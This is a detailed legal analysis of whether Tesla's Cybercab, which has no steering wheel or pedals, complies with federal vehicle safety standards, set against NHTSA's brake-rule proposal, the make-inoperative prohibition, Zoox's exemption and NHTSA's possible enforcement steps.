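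NHTSA never finally ruled that the steering rack satisfied the standard. It said that even if it agreed with Google about the wheel, interpretation alone could not solve the problem of the missing hand control. This weakens, but does not make unfair, an objection that a lawyer for Tesla might raise: if NHTSA could read "steering wheel rotation" generously because of the rule's purpose, it should also consider that purpose when reading "foot control" for the brake.

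Tesla could therefore win the argument about the steering wheel and still fail to comply with the same paragraph. It might avoid this if a passenger can cancel the signals by hand, perhaps on the touchscreen. NHTSA asked in the special order whether the car has a manual control for them. The headlights raise a similar problem. No. 108 requires a means of switching between high and low beams by moving "the driver's hand or foot", and NHTSA held Google to those words as well. Tesla may be able to use the standard's separate provisions for semi-automatic switching, which Google had not asked about.

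### The 2022 rule

In 2022 NHTSA amended 13 standards on crashworthiness, meaning how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash, to account for cars without manual controls. Under the proposal behind the rule, as described in AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Issues Rulemaking for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, the usual driver's seat in a car with no steering wheel, for example, would have to give the frontal protection that the standards require for a passenger.

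This rule is sometimes relevant to the Cybercab, but it does not remove the requirement for a brake pedal. NHTSA numbers its crashworthiness standards in the 200s. The standards on brakes, mirrors and lights are in the 100s, which are meant to prevent crashes, and they needed their own amendments.

NHTSA's proposals for those other standards now use a term from the rule, "manually operated driving controls", which lets the agency write one requirement for cars that have such controls and another for cars that do not. The agency did not have this distinction when it wrote S5.3.1 in the 1990s. By 2022 it knew that companies wanted to build cars without pedals, because Google had asked about one and General Motors had petitioned for one, but it did not change the brake requirement. It is therefore difficult to explain S5.3.1 as something that NHTSA forgot to update.

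### The June 2026 brake proposal

On June 26, 2026, a little over two months before the Cybercab launch, NHTSA published a proposal to amend Standard No. 135. The proposal would require a foot control for the service brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake only in vehicles with manual controls. In a car without them, onboard systems would have to apply the brakes. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer could not rely on a system that only sends braking commands from outside the car.

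The car would still have to stop in the same distance. The standard now measures that distance from the moment somebody applies force to the brake control until the car comes to rest, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. For a car without a pedal, NHTSA would start measuring when the driving software sends the electronic command to brake. The "service brake control" would be the part that turns that command into physical force. NHTSA would also replace the specified pedal force in its brake tests with inputs that the manufacturer specifies.

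Other changes concern the parking brake and warnings:

- The parking brake would no longer have to work by friction, but it would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20 percent slope, and stay engaged by mechanical means alone.
- The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, since any passenger might want to know about a fault before deciding to ride.
- The light would not have to come on merely because the parking brake was engaged.

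The stopping tests show that the brakes work when the software applies them, but not that it applies them at the right time. Sidley notes that NHTSA explicitly left that question out and took no position on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop. The agency plans to deal with passengers' commands through its power over safety defects for now, and later through standards for the driving software.

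If NHTSA adopted the proposal unchanged, a Cybercab without manual controls would no longer need a brake pedal. It would still have to meet the other requirements, such as the visible warning light. Riders seem to have found a joystick on the touchscreen, which might count as a manual control if a passenger could drive the car with it. The foot-brake requirement could then apply. That would probably depend on what the joystick does and who can use it.

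### Where the proposals stand

The brake proposal in the Federal Register is a notice of proposed rulemaking, on which NHTSA takes comments before deciding what to do, but some trade publications treated it as a finished rule. J. J. Keller's *Commonsense update to AV brake pedal requirements* (2026), for instance, said in July that NHTSA had "recently removed the mandate". NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, may have encouraged the mistake because its list of "key updates" is in the present tense, though it also says that the agency had "commenced rulemaking".

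NHTSA extended the July 27 comment deadline by 30 days after a law firm asked for more time (NHTSA, 2026). The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators filed its comments on the last day, August 26 (AAMVA, 2026), eight days before the Cybercab went into service.

NHTSA issued 14 final rules on June 3, according to Covington (2026), but those rules removed obsolete text from the standards and are separate from the driverless-car proposals. The table shows the main proposals that affect cars without manual controls.

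| Standard | Change for cars without manual controls | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| No. 102, gear selection | No need to display the gear position | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Nos. 103 and 104, defrosting and wipers | Neither standard would apply | Proposed in March 2026; comments closed April 15 |
| No. 110, tire information | Label goes on the left if the car has no "driver's side" | Proposed April 1, 2026; comments closed May 1 |
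| No. 135, brakes | No foot or hand control needed | Proposed June 26, 2026; comments closed August 26 |
| No. 108, lighting | No published proposal as of late June | Work under way by September |
| No. 111, mirrors | No published proposal as of late June | Work under way by September |

There seems to have been no final rule on brakes, mirrors or lighting since NHTSA announced its Cybercab investigation in September.

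Some of the changes are fairly uncontroversial. In *CR comments to NHTSA on the notice of proposed rulemaking*, Consumer Reports accepted that the reason for requiring wipers, to let a human driver see out, may not apply in the same way to these cars.

A final rule might come too late for Cybercabs that Tesla has already built. As NHTSA reminded Google, a manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets the standards in effect on the date of manufacture. NHTSA's proposal on defrosting and wipers would apply the changes to vehicles built at least 180 days after the final rule. If NHTSA treated brakes similarly, the new rule would let Tesla build later Cybercabs without pedals but would not make the earlier ones compliant.

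### Whether the proposal shows that the pedal is compulsory now

The June proposal can be read as evidence that a car like the Cybercab currently needs a brake pedal, since NHTSA would have little reason to remove a requirement that did not apply. Much of what the agency has published supports this reading. Its press release said the change would "eliminate the mandate" for pedals in cars that only software drives. It added that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once the updates are complete, which implies that some companies need them now.

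Other documents also suggest that such standards apply to a car without a driver. In its notice of Zoox's exemption request, NHTSA (2026) called eight standards "applicable" to the company's car. Sidley advised manufacturers that the existing brake requirements continue to apply until a final rule takes effect.

Tesla could reply that agencies also amend rules to make their existing meaning clearer, and that NHTSA is only now writing down a distinction that was always there. This argument has some support in the official summary of the brake proposal, where NHTSA wrote that the changes would "distinguish" how the rules apply to cars with and without manual controls and would "clarify" definitions and requirements.

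The proposed amendment on tire labels may only confirm what the standard already allowed. No. 110 requires a label on the "driver's side" of the car. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it could put the label on the left side of a car that no person could drive. In 2026 the agency proposed to write that answer into the standard. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* describes the purpose as "to enable compliance", which, read on its own, suggests that compliance had been impossible.

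A proposal to change a rule does not by itself show that a car breaks the existing one. But in the same 2016 letter that allowed Google to put the label on the left, NHTSA told Google that its car would not comply with the foot-brake requirement. The agency said then that it would have to amend the standard, and it proposed to do so in June, so the proposal is hard to describe as a clarification of what the agency had always meant.

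The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would address the question more generally by preventing NHTSA's standards from requiring manual controls in vehicles that only software drives, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. The bill is weak evidence about the present law, because supporters could say either that it removes a requirement or that it prevents an argument about whether one exists. The plain words of S5.3.1 and NHTSA's answer to Google, which both predate the Cybercab, are much stronger evidence.

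## Whether temporary controls could make the car compliant

If the foot-brake requirement applies to the Cybercab, Tesla might still argue that it complied by fitting a brake pedal that is removed before passengers get in. Tesla has not publicly claimed this, and NHTSA asked about such a pedal in the special order without stating that Tesla had fitted one.

The idea comes partly from wording. NHTSA used the qualifier "permanently attached" for the missing controls, which is odd if the car could never have a steering wheel. Potter reported in November, when orders opened, that Tesla describes the Cybercab as having no wheel or pedals in its "normal setup", which suggests that it has another setup. These phrases alone would be weak evidence, because lawyers add such qualifiers out of habit, but Tesla has also built some Cybercabs with a wheel and pedals.

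### Evidence that the controls exist

The best evidence is Tesla's manual for emergency crews, dated June 8, about three months before the launch. On a page headed "Cybercab Variants", Tesla says some of the cars have a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake pedal "to facilitate testing and validation of safety systems".

The steering wheel in these cars is "steer-by-wire", so it sends an electronic signal and has no shaft connecting it to the front wheels. The pedals are electronic too. This should make removable controls easier to design, since a technician would mainly have to unplug them.

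The other changes on Tesla's list make the controls seem less like an accessory. The driver's front airbag moves into the steering wheel, extra structures support the steering column, and a child seat can no longer be secured on that side. A workshop could presumably reverse these changes, but doing so at the curb between passengers seems impractical.

People have seen such cars on the road and at the factory. The blog post *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026) includes an eyewitness account of three sightings, each of a Cybercab with a full set of controls and a person driving. Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla, reported that an observer had spotted about 14 cars without steering wheels outside the Texas factory in April. It contrasted them with earlier cars in the crash-test area, which had temporary steering wheels and pedals.

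Teslarati added that the earlier cars carried these controls "to meet current federal regulations". The site doesn't attribute this explanation to Tesla; if it were Tesla's own, it would nearly answer NHTSA's question. Federal law lets established manufacturers test noncompliant cars on public roads, so federal rules may not have required the controls on the test cars. The blog post instead says the cars had the controls because Tesla's software in California is a driver-assistance system that requires a person behind the wheel.

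A device like a video game controller may be a simpler temporary control. InsideEVs' *Tesla's CyberCab Can Be Driven With An Xbox-Like Controller* relays a report from unnamed sources that Tesla built the car to work with one. If production cars still accept such a device, a person may be able to attach it temporarily and drive the car. It would not help Tesla meet the brake standard, because it is operated by hand rather than by foot.

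None of this evidence shows removable controls in the cars that carry passengers. Teslarati's *Tesla sends production Cybercab with no steering wheel, pedals to on-road testing* reports that Tesla confirmed it built its first production cars without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's rider guide describes the cabin and trunk but doesn't mention a stored wheel or pedals.

### The chain of questions in requests 5 to 7

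NHTSA first asked whether a person can drive a Cybercab using temporarily attached controls. Tesla presumably had to say yes for its test variants, if the request covers them. For ordinary production cars, the answer depends on whether they have the connections and software to accept a wheel or a controller. The joystick that riders found on the touchscreen is built into the car, so this question may not cover it, but NHTSA asked about touchscreen controls separately.

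NHTSA then asked whether Tesla had relied on the temporary controls "or other driver equipment", as CarScoops put it, when it certified the car. That phrase would cover a mirror, which is not really a control. If NHTSA had asked only about the controls, Tesla could have relied on a removable mirror and still truthfully answered no.

A company's engineers might attach a pedal only as test equipment, to help show that the brakes are strong enough. The brakes remain as strong after the engineers remove it. But if the company counts the pedal as the foot control that the standard requires, the car needs to have it.

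Tesla says its variants are for testing and validation, which is consistent with using a pedal as test equipment. So Tesla would not necessarily hurt its case by answering that it relied on temporary controls. NHTSA next asked which standards depended on those controls, and a detailed enough answer should distinguish the two uses. If Tesla listed only "No. 135", the matter would remain open, because that standard contains both the stopping tests and the foot-control requirement.

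The question about the make-inoperative prohibition applies only if Tesla relied on driver equipment to certify the car. Tesla could avoid the question by answering that it did not, but it would then need another explanation for the missing brake pedal.

### The make-inoperative prohibition

Congress added the prohibition to the vehicle safety law in 1974, and it is now section 30122 of title 49. It applies to manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses, but not to ordinary owners. Owners who take the mirrors off their cars at home therefore do not break this law, although they may break a state one.

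Tesla makes the Cybercab and owns the robotaxis it operates, so it might argue that it removes controls from those cars as their owner. But the section contains no exception for a manufacturer that works on its own vehicles.

A listed business may not "knowingly make inoperative any part of a device or element of design" that is in a vehicle "in compliance with an applicable motor vehicle safety standard". A device is a piece of equipment, such as a brake pedal or a mirror. An element of design is broader and can include how a part is built or positioned, such as a steering column built to collapse in a crash. Removing a required part is about the clearest way to make it inoperative.

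The section protects "any part" of the equipment that meets the standard, and No. 135 specifically requires the foot control for the brakes. The section therefore covers that control even though, as Tesla could fairly reply, the Cybercab's brakes still work because the software applies them.

"Knowingly" excludes accidents, such as a mechanic damaging a sensor without noticing. Courts usually read the word to mean that someone knew what they were doing, not that they knew it was illegal. Tesla's removal of a steering wheel would almost certainly be deliberate. If Tesla had attached the wheel and pedals to comply with a standard, a claim that it thought no applicable standard required them would be hard to believe.

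The main exception covers a business that reasonably believes nobody will use the vehicle while the equipment is inoperative, apart from testing or similar use during maintenance or repair. A garage can therefore disconnect a brake light while it works on the wiring. The exception doesn't help Tesla, because it intends to use the robotaxi without the controls.

NHTSA can also create exemptions by regulation and define what "make inoperative" means. It has used the exemption power to let repair businesses adapt cars for people with disabilities, even if that means disabling equipment that a standard requires. Those rules do not cover a manufacturer that removes the controls from a robotaxi. A narrower exception, for certain seat-belt warning devices, does not apply to the Cybercab either.

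The AV START Act, a 2017 Senate bill, would have let manufacturers temporarily disable a steering wheel or brake pedal while software did all of the driving, apparently out of concern that the prohibition might otherwise prevent this. The bill did not become law, and in any case it dealt with controls that stay in the car.

### Three ways Tesla might have used the controls

Temporary controls could justify the certificate only if the car had the required equipment when the law required it to comply, and only if Tesla could lawfully run the car without that equipment afterward. Whether both conditions hold depends on what Tesla did with the controls, which outsiders do not know.

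If Tesla built each car with a steering wheel and pedals, certified it, and removed them before it carried anyone, the car could have met the brake standard when Tesla attached the certification label, because it would still have had a foot control. But running the car without the pedal would be unlawful, because Tesla, as a manufacturer, would have deliberately disabled required equipment in a car it meant to use.

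Tesla could not solve this by removing the controls earlier. Section 30112 bans introducing noncompliant cars into interstate commerce as well as selling them, so it can apply to cars that Tesla keeps for its own fleet. If Tesla removed the pedal before putting a car into service, the car would not comply when it entered service. Removing the pedal later would fall under the make-inoperative prohibition.

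Under NHTSA's certification rules, a business that adds or removes a "readily attachable" part, such as a mirror, before a car's first sale does not have to certify the car again. Tesla might cite this provision as a sign that the rules tolerate removable equipment. However, the provision only exempts the business from adding a new label, and the car must still meet the standards.

Tesla might instead supply the car with a wheel and pedals stowed in the trunk for someone to attach. It would then be doubtful whether the car had the required equipment, since a pedal in the trunk doesn't activate anything.

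The definition of manually operated driving controls in NHTSA's 2022 crashworthiness rule supports the same conclusion. It covers only controls that are "positioned such that they can be used by an occupant". The definition does not govern the current brake standard, but it makes it harder to argue that NHTSA generally treats stowed controls as if they were in place.

The agency has made exceptions for removable parts elsewhere. Its door-lock standard, No. 206, excludes doors designed to be easily removed from vehicles that people can drive without them. The foot-brake paragraph has no similar exception.

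Putting the steering wheel in the trunk would also remove the driver's front airbag, which is inside the wheel in Tesla's test variants. To protect a passenger in that seat, the car would need another airbag in the dashboard and some way of switching between them.

The argument would be stronger for cars that Tesla sells to the public. If Tesla delivered a Cybercab with the pedal attached and the buyer removed it at home, the car would have had its foot control at the time of sale, and no business on the list would have disabled it. NHTSA might still object that Tesla designed the car for this and encouraged buyers to do it. There is no sign that Tesla plans to sell Cybercabs this way, and the argument would not cover the robotaxis that Tesla has operated itself since September.

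The public evidence best fits a simpler arrangement, in which Tesla put controls in its test cars and built the production cars without them. In that case, nobody removes anything from a production car, so the make-inoperative prohibition would not apply and Tesla could easily answer NHTSA's question about removal.

But the production car would never have had a foot control. A manufacturer can test one car and use the results to certify others that share the relevant features. Stopping distances from a test variant might support the certificate for a production Cybercab with the same brakes, if the software operates them in the same way as the electronic pedal. The variant's pedal still cannot count as the production car's pedal, just as the mirrors on one car cannot satisfy the mirror requirement for another.

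Even the variant's test results would apply only partly to the car without controls. The variant has a steering column and a wheel-mounted airbag in front of the left seat, so it may protect a person there differently in a frontal crash. Tesla would need separate evidence for that seat as passengers use it.

### Combining temporary controls with the other argument

Temporary controls are hard to reconcile with the claim that driver standards do not apply to the Cybercab. That claim depends on the car having no human driver, but it can have one if someone can plug in a wheel and pedals and drive it.

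Attaching the controls would also make it harder to excuse the car from the other standards written for drivers. A driver needs mirrors, for example, but Tesla's list of the key differences in its test variants doesn't include them. The list may be incomplete, but a Cybercab with only a wheel and pedals added would have trouble meeting the rear visibility standard. This may be why NHTSA asked Tesla to answer so many of its questions for the car both with and without the temporary controls.

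Tesla could still argue that no standard requires a brake pedal in a car without a driver, but that if one does, a removable pedal satisfied it. The two arguments would be factually consistent as long as Tesla had actually fitted the pedal.

The fallback is weakest if the brake standard applies to the Cybercab, which is the only case where Tesla would need it. The make-inoperative prohibition covers only equipment that meets an "applicable" standard, so Tesla may remove a pedal that the standard never required. But if the standard does apply, a pedal could help Tesla comply, and Tesla could not then lawfully remove it and carry passengers.

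## Exemption as the alternative, and the case of Zoox

A company that wants to build a car without a brake pedal can also ask NHTSA for an exemption. It must accept that a standard applies and that its vehicle does not meet it, then show that it qualifies for relief on a ground in the statute. An exemption covers a limited number of vehicles for a limited time. Zoox initially certified that its car, which has no manual controls, met the standards, as Tesla has done with the Cybercab. It accepted an exemption almost three years after NHTSA first ordered it to explain that certification.

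### How a Part 555 exemption works

Congress created the main exemption power in section 30113 of title 49, and NHTSA carries it out under Part 555 of its regulations. The agency must find that an exemption is consistent with the public interest and the vehicle safety law. It must also find that the applicant meets one of four grounds in the U.S. Code's *General exemptions*:

- Complying would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
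- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Complying would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one without an exemption.

Only a manufacturer that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in its latest year of production can apply for an exemption on the ground of hardship, which rules out Tesla. An exemption on any other ground lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12-month period.

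Overall safety is the natural ground for a robotaxi exemption, because a company can admit that its car lacks a required pedal and still argue that the car as a whole is as safe as one that has it.

NHTSA set out the procedure in its *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. When an application arrives, the agency publishes a notice and puts the application in a public file, minus anything the company claims is confidential. It invites comments either then or after getting more information, and later publishes its decision with reasons. An exempt vehicle must carry a permanent label identifying the standards it does not have to meet.

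NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, and these apply to each exempt vehicle for its whole life, even though the company may build such vehicles for only two or three years. The agency can also end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest or that was based on false information.

The exemption process has been slow. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, sought an exemption for its Origin shuttle and never received one, according to InsideEVs. When NHTSA announced a faster process in June 2025, it said the old one had been "rightly criticized" for taking years.

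One change separates the decision to exempt a vehicle from the details of how it may operate. NHTSA can now issue an "operational authorization" with the exemption, covering matters such as where the vehicles may run. The agency can update this authorization as the software improves.

Another change could help Tesla if it ever applied for an exemption. Until July 2026, an exemption covered only vehicles built on or after the date it took effect. An interim NHTSA rule now lets the agency's administrator include existing vehicles. The estimated 1,000 Cybercabs in the September investigation would fit within the annual limit on exempt vehicles. The rule may still change, since NHTSA later gave the public another 30 days to comment.

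### The program for demonstrations

Section 30114 separately allows NHTSA to exempt vehicles for purposes such as research, demonstrations and racing. Congress set no numerical limit on these exemptions and did not require NHTSA to find that the vehicle is as safe as a compliant one. The agency uses this power for driverless cars through its Automated Vehicle Exemption Program.

NHTSA exempted 347 imported automated vehicles under the program from 2016 through 2024, according to its letter to Zoox (NHTSA, 2025). In 2025, it extended the program to vehicles built in the United States.

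A demonstration exemption would be of little use to Tesla's paid service, because when NHTSA granted one to Zoox, it barred the company from keeping fares. NHTSA imposed that condition itself, and the statute does not mention fares. Zoox had argued that Congress did not expressly prohibit commercial activity, and that NHTSA had recently recognized that it could allow some.

### Zoox's self-certification

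Zoox's vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other and can travel in either direction. The company certified it on June 30, 2022, and announced this in July. NHTSA sent a special order in September, and Zoox answered on November 7.

The public copy of that answer (Zoox, 2022) leaves out large sections that the company claimed were confidential, but it includes several pages of legal argument. It is probably the best available guide to what Tesla might have written. NHTSA asked both companies some of the same questions, including whether a turn signal cancels when the steering wheel turns.

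Zoox began with the standards for passenger cars and worked out which parts applied to its design. It found it could assess compliance with 20 standards using NHTSA's published test procedures. Four more needed minor adjustments, and Zoox devised its own way of applying the controls for another three.

Zoox said some requirements "could be read to require" particular hardware or manual controls. For these, it considered the rule's safety purpose and how NHTSA had treated new technology before. It also relied on the statute's definition of a safety standard as a minimum standard for performance. On that view, NHTSA should regulate how well a car stops, for example, and leave the choice of parts to the manufacturer.

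Zoox could accept that the brake standard applied and argue that its vehicle satisfied the standard's purpose, without claiming that a standard for drivers cannot apply to a driverless car. The redactions hide whether Zoox made this argument about the foot control.

Zoox had useful precedents. In 1999 NHTSA considered a hybrid car whose automatic engine restart did not fit the literal wording of Standard No. 102. The agency said it would update the standard and, in the meantime, interpret it according to its purpose. In January 2016 the agency decided that a car could itself apply a brake that another standard required "to be depressed".

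Tesla would presumably like the same treatment while NHTSA rewrites the brake standard. But NHTSA chose those generous readings itself, and only weeks after the January 2016 letter it refused to read the foot-brake requirement that way for Google. The wording also differs, because No. 135 specifies a foot control, while a rule that a brake must be depressed doesn't say what must depress it.

### How NHTSA and Zoox settled the dispute

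Zoox's answer did not satisfy NHTSA, which opened an audit query (AQ23001) covering 64 vehicles on March 3, 2023. The agency inspected two of them and sent Zoox a report in December 2024 listing "multiple apparent noncompliances", according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case.

In June 2025 Zoox asked for a demonstration exemption. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), it still maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith, under "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It acknowledged NHTSA's position that even a car that only software can drive needs certain hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors. Zoox suggested that NHTSA could resolve any ambiguity by interpretation, but understood the agency to believe that an exemption was required.

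Zoox addressed this letter to Peter Simshauser, the chief counsel who signed Tesla's special order 15 months later.

NHTSA granted the exemption on August 4, 2025, and closed the investigation the same day. Zoox had to cover or remove any statement that the vehicles met all applicable standards. It could not sell them, and at first it could run no more than 50 at a time. It had to keep them off the road in heavy rain or winds above 25 miles per hour, and report any crash within one business day.

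The exemption left out some 2023 vehicles, which Zoox had stopped using on public roads. NHTSA's closing document mentions no fine or recall.

Zoox settled without admitting that its certificate was wrong, and no court considered its argument, so Tesla can say that no court has rejected it. But the case adds to the evidence that Tesla had reason to know NHTSA's view, because the agency had applied it to a very similar vehicle before the Cybercab launch.

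### The July 2026 exemption

The demonstration exemption did not let Zoox run a business, so on August 22, 2025, the company applied for an exemption under Part 555. According to NHTSA's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), Zoox described its vehicle as lacking the brake pedal "required by" Standard No. 135. That wording may be NHTSA's paraphrase, but applying for an exemption from a requirement makes sense only if the requirement applies.

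NHTSA asked Zoox for more information, then opened the application to public comment and received 120 responses. Supporters included disability groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, while organized labor criticized it, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption on the ground of overall safety, effective from July 31, 2026, through July 31, 2028. It had taken a little over 11 months. The exemption covers parts of eight standards:

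- No. 103, windshield defrosting
- No. 104, windshield wipers and washers
- No. 108, lighting
- No. 111, rear visibility
- No. 135, brakes
- No. 201, protection when occupants strike the interior
- No. 205, window glass
- No. 208, occupant protection in crashes

Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, far more than it needed immediately. Its whole fleet was 105 vehicles that month, when it recalled them all to update their software, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026).

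NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving software worked properly. Many of the conditions concern that software. Zoox must keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where the vehicles run. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* adds that Zoox must report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and that NHTSA can order every vehicle to stop if it sees an imminent danger.

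### Zoox and Tesla compared

| | Zoox, under its 2026 exemption | Tesla, under its own certification |
|---|---|---|
| Legal theory | The vehicle does not meet parts of eight standards but is as safe overall as one that does | The car meets every applicable standard; the detailed reasoning is confidential |
| Production limit | 2,500 vehicles a year for two years | None, if the certification is valid |
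| Reporting | Monthly reports and incident reports as conditions of the exemption, besides the general rules | The general rules, such as NHTSA's standing order on crash reports |
| Fares | Allowed, subject to state and local approval | Charged since September 3, 2026 |
| Sale to the public | Prohibited | Orders open to selected customers since November |

NHTSA chose to impose the ban on sales as a condition for Zoox. Congress expected companies to sell exempt vehicles and let the agency require written notice to the first buyer. Tesla could therefore ask for an exemption that allows sales, though NHTSA might be reluctant to give up the control it has over a fleet with a single owner.

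### Why Tesla would avoid the limit

The limit of 2,500 cars a year is far too low for the millions of Cybercabs that Elon Musk wants to build. At $29,990 each, 2,500 cars would bring in about $75 million a year, which is very little compared with the cost of designing a car and equipping a factory. Zoox can operate within the limit for now because its fleet is small. Axios noted that Tesla could have a huge advantage over Zoox if the Cybercab's certification survives.

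The limit arguably does not cover robotaxis that a company keeps, since the statute counts vehicles "to be sold", but NHTSA applies it to them anyway. Its guidance describes the limit as covering vehicles that a company sells, leases or operates commercially, and Zoox, which sells none, asked for no more than 2,500 a year. Even if Tesla won this argument, the limit would still apply to the cars it plans to sell to customers.

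Applying for an exemption would also be awkward for Tesla now, because the company would have to identify the requirements that the Cybercab does not meet while taking orders for cars it has certified as meeting all of them. Zoox also applied after certifying its vehicle, and insisted that the original certificate had been reasonable, but it was not charging fares or selling cars at the time.

### Whether self-certification bypasses Congress

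NHTSA called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicle instead of seeking an available exemption. Critics can make the same complaint about Tesla. Congress created an exemption for vehicles that fail a standard but are as safe as those that comply. It limits the number of vehicles and requires public comment and a decision by NHTSA. A manufacturer that decides for itself that it can omit a required part because its car is just as safe without it avoids all three.

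In *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, Stan (2026) acknowledges that Tesla has not invented a shortcut and says the dispute is over whether self-certification can cover a car missing specified controls.

The complaint is strongest against an argument based on a standard's purpose, such as Zoox's in 2022. Claiming that software makes a foot brake unnecessary is very close to claiming that the car is equally safe without one, and the exemption process exists to test that second claim. The complaint is weaker where the wording of a standard may not cover the car at all, as with the requirement that a mirror give "the driver" a view.

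If Tesla can avoid the limit by certifying its own car, other companies have little reason to apply for exemptions and accept their conditions. The public would also have less to review, because it could read and comment on much of Zoox's application, while Tesla's reasoning remains confidential.

### Tesla's choice and the bills in Congress

NHTSA said in September that Tesla had not petitioned for an exemption, according to Stan. Tesla does not appear to have done so since. An application made in the last few weeks might not be public yet, because NHTSA took about a month to publish its first notice of Zoox's application.

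The annual limit also appears unchanged as of early December 2026. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* says a draft bill from Representative Guthrie would raise it to 90,000, but the article misstates how long exemptions currently last and may not be reliable on the details. Even 90,000 a year would be far below what Musk has in mind.

The SELF DRIVE Act would help Tesla more, because it would remove the need for an exemption for missing controls. A House subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Brooks (2026), testifying for the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, had objected that the draft would allow commercial service without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

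*House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the full committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on the bill by June. The committee had passed the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, without major provisions on driverless cars. Covington reports that this act would give NHTSA one year to decide each exemption request, slightly longer than Zoox waited. In August Baker Donelson said efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled, and there is no sign that either chamber has since passed a bill raising the limit.

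## How NHTSA has responded and what it can order

As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have accepted or rejected Tesla's certification, or to have announced anything about the audit since Tesla replied on October 30. The latest evidence is a November 6 report by Rivers on the reply, which mentions no finding, follow-up request or vehicle test.

In October, before Tesla replied, NHTSA declined to comment for a Reuters story that ran in Claims Journal as *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026). Its public position has not changed since September, when it called the audit an "enforcement action", a strong term for an inquiry that had not yet produced any findings.

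NHTSA's five weeks of silence probably mean very little. After Zoox answered an NHTSA special order in November 2022, the agency took almost four months to open an audit query and another 21 months to send the company a list of apparent noncompliances. If NHTSA again took almost four months, its next public step on the Cybercab would come in late February 2027.

Congress seems to have been quiet about the audit too. Senator Markey wrote to NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, in June, but that was before the Cybercab launch and about a different subject. He complained that Tesla appeared to have promoted its driving software with misleading safety statistics (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

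### The possible outcomes

| Outcome | Legal step |
|---|---|
| NHTSA closes the audit | A closing document from the agency |
| Settlement | An agreement with Tesla, plus an exemption if the cars will still lack required equipment |
| Recall | Tesla decides that the car is noncompliant, or NHTSA does so after hearing from Tesla |
| No recall despite a noncompliance | Tesla petitions NHTSA, which takes public comments and agrees that the failure is inconsequential to safety |
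| Civil penalties | Tesla agrees to pay, or the government sues |
| An order to stop | The Attorney General sues and a federal court grants an injunction |

Closing the audit would be NHTSA's easiest option, but it would not make the Cybercab legal if the car fails a standard, and NHTSA could open another investigation later. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a future administration could pursue Tesla over the first Cybercabs until September 2031. Tesla would then argue that it had relied on the agency's decision to close the audit.

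In a settlement, NHTSA could accept a smaller penalty in return for Tesla's promise to change the car or limit the fleet. It could not give Tesla permission to keep building noncompliant cars, because Congress provided exemptions for that. In the Zoox case, NHTSA combined a settlement with an exemption.

To order a recall, NHTSA would first have to make an initial decision that the Cybercab fails a standard. It would then have to give Tesla the information behind that decision, publish a notice and let Tesla and others respond. It could order Tesla to notify owners and provide a remedy only after making a final decision. Most recalls don't involve this procedure because the manufacturer itself decides that its vehicles are noncompliant, and then has five working days to report it.

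NHTSA would need a court order to take the Cybercab off the road against Tesla's wishes. Unless a violation was knowing and willful, the law generally requires the agency to warn the company first and give it a reasonable chance to comply. By contrast, under the terms of Zoox's exemption, NHTSA could stop that company's fleet without a court order if there were an imminent danger.

A judge would not have to accept NHTSA's reading of its standards. The Supreme Court held in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that courts defer to an agency's interpretation of its own rule only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous. Deference could help NHTSA with the mirror requirement, but the agency should not need it on the brake pedal.

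### Cars that Tesla keeps

Elon Musk said in October that Tesla would own most Cybercabs and use them in its ride service, according to Claims Journal. Those cars still have to meet federal safety standards, because section 30112 bans introducing a noncompliant vehicle into interstate commerce as well as selling one. NHTSA treated Zoox's vehicles as needing an exemption even though Zoox sold none.

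The ban may restrict the cars Tesla keeps more than the ones it sells. It stops applying to a car once someone first buys it in good faith for use rather than resale, so a customer could keep driving a noncompliant Cybercab without violating section 30112. A car Tesla keeps has no such buyer, so the ban continues to apply to it.

Tesla could argue that it introduces each car into commerce only once, on its first trip, and that later trips are not new violations. The statute is unclear on this. Even if Tesla is right, the ban would cover every new robotaxi it wanted to put into service.

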